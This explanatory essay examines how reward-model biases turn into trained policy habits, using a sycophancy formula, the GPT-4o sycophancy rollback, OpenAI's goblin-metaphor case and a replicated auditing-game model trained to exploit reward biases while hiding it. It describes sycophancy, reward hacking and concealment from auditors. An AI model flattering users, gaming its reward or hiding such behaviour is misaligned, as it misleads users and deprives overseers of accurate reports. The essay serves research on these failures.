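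*Reward Bias Substitution* proves more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. Training moves the policy towards responses that may be rare or absent in the set, and the outcome depends on how the reward model scores those responses. The paper surveys 30 published repairs and finds that none was reported with the evidence needed to show that it succeeded.

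It recommends testing repairs on responses that a policy produces when optimized against the reward model, starting from at least two different policies, and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. This can be done without full training by using best-of-N, which takes less compute. It samples many responses from a policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. He and colleagues could run best-of-N with the original, control and repaired versions of RM-Mistral-7B and count how often each version selects padded or falsely precise answers.

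### How a difference in reward becomes a habit

A bias that shows up in edited responses won't necessarily show up in a trained policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that whether training increases or decreases sycophancy depends on whether the policy's pre-training responses that endorse the user's belief tend to receive higher rewards than its other responses (a covariance).

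For a single prompt, the formula for the ideal trained policy gives a simple approximation. Let $p$ be the share of responses that agree with the user before training, and let $g$ be the average reward of those responses minus the average reward of the others. When the penalty on drift is strong, the share changes by about

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,g}{\beta}$$

If 30% of responses agree with the user, then with a gap of 0.5 and $\beta=1$ that share rises by about 10 points, to 40%. If only one response in a thousand has some attribute, the same gap raises its share by about 0.05 points. This is why Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces may never affect a policy, even though it has a large effect on edited responses.

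The gap $g$ is also a naive comparison of the kind that *RATE* was designed to replace. But the naive comparison is the relevant one for predicting what a policy will do, provided that it uses the policy's own responses. If a reward model rewards only useful examples, and longer responses contain more of them, training will make responses longer even though length itself has no effect on the reward. So a treatment effect of zero shows that a reward model doesn't reward length itself, but training a policy on it can still make responses longer.

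Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and caused sycophancy to drift in every configuration they considered. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one that training would otherwise have produced.

The unpenalised policies in *Reward Bias Substitution* expressed no more confidence after training than before, even though the reward model had favoured unhedged answers in Fein and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Llama 3.2 3B seldom hedged to begin with, which would make $p(1-p)$ small. The two experiments also measured confidence differently, so their results may not conflict.

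### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

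OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift.

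This is a developer's own account of a reward signal affecting a policy that millions of people used, but it is weaker evidence of causation. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed only the new signal. The rollback undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which one was responsible either. The ratings may also have reflected what users liked at the time, in which case the signal accurately predicted users' votes, even though it was spurious by OpenAI's standard.

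The episode also shows that such a problem can pass ordinary tests. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

### Goblins

A better-documented case comes from OpenAI, whose models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in others.

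OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. OpenAI had applied this signal only when the instructions asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. A search of GPT-5.5's training data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, so the habit may have spread partly through the reuse of model outputs as training examples.

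Here the investigators had measurements of both the reward and the policy, which the account of GPT-4o lacks. But they compared different outputs, and an output that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same output would change little else, and would show whether the word itself raised the reward. Whether the word or the playfulness raised the reward matters less for explaining the policy's drift, because a word that merely accompanies rewarded playfulness will spread too.

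OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigation found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them in Codex, its coding tool. Correcting a reward signal doesn't remove a habit that a policy has already learned, and later models can learn the same habit if the policy's outputs have become training data.

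### A policy trained on invented biases

In Anthropic's auditing game, researchers trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models while hiding that it did so, and four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B and published the details in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for numbers with needless decimal places. Then they sampled responses and trained the model to favour those with higher rewards. A language model, not a reward model, computed these rewards by classifying which biases applied to each prompt and counting how many of them the response exploited. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that real reward models have these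 preferences, or that ordinary training passes them on.

Sheshadri and colleagues do show that a policy can pick up a rewarded feature by reading about it. They excluded from the reward training five biases that the documents had described, and the model came to exploit those more often too. In principle, a policy could learn about triple spaces this way without first producing them by chance.

The model's reason for using the features is less certain. OpenAI's alignment blog describes a similar case where a model learns from documents that a grader rewards a certain style of code and starts writing in that style. The model may be seeking the reward, but it may also have inferred that users want the style, or the documents may just have brought the style to its attention. OpenAI's test separates these explanations by giving the grader and another party, such as the user, opposite preferences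 and seeing whose preference the model follows.
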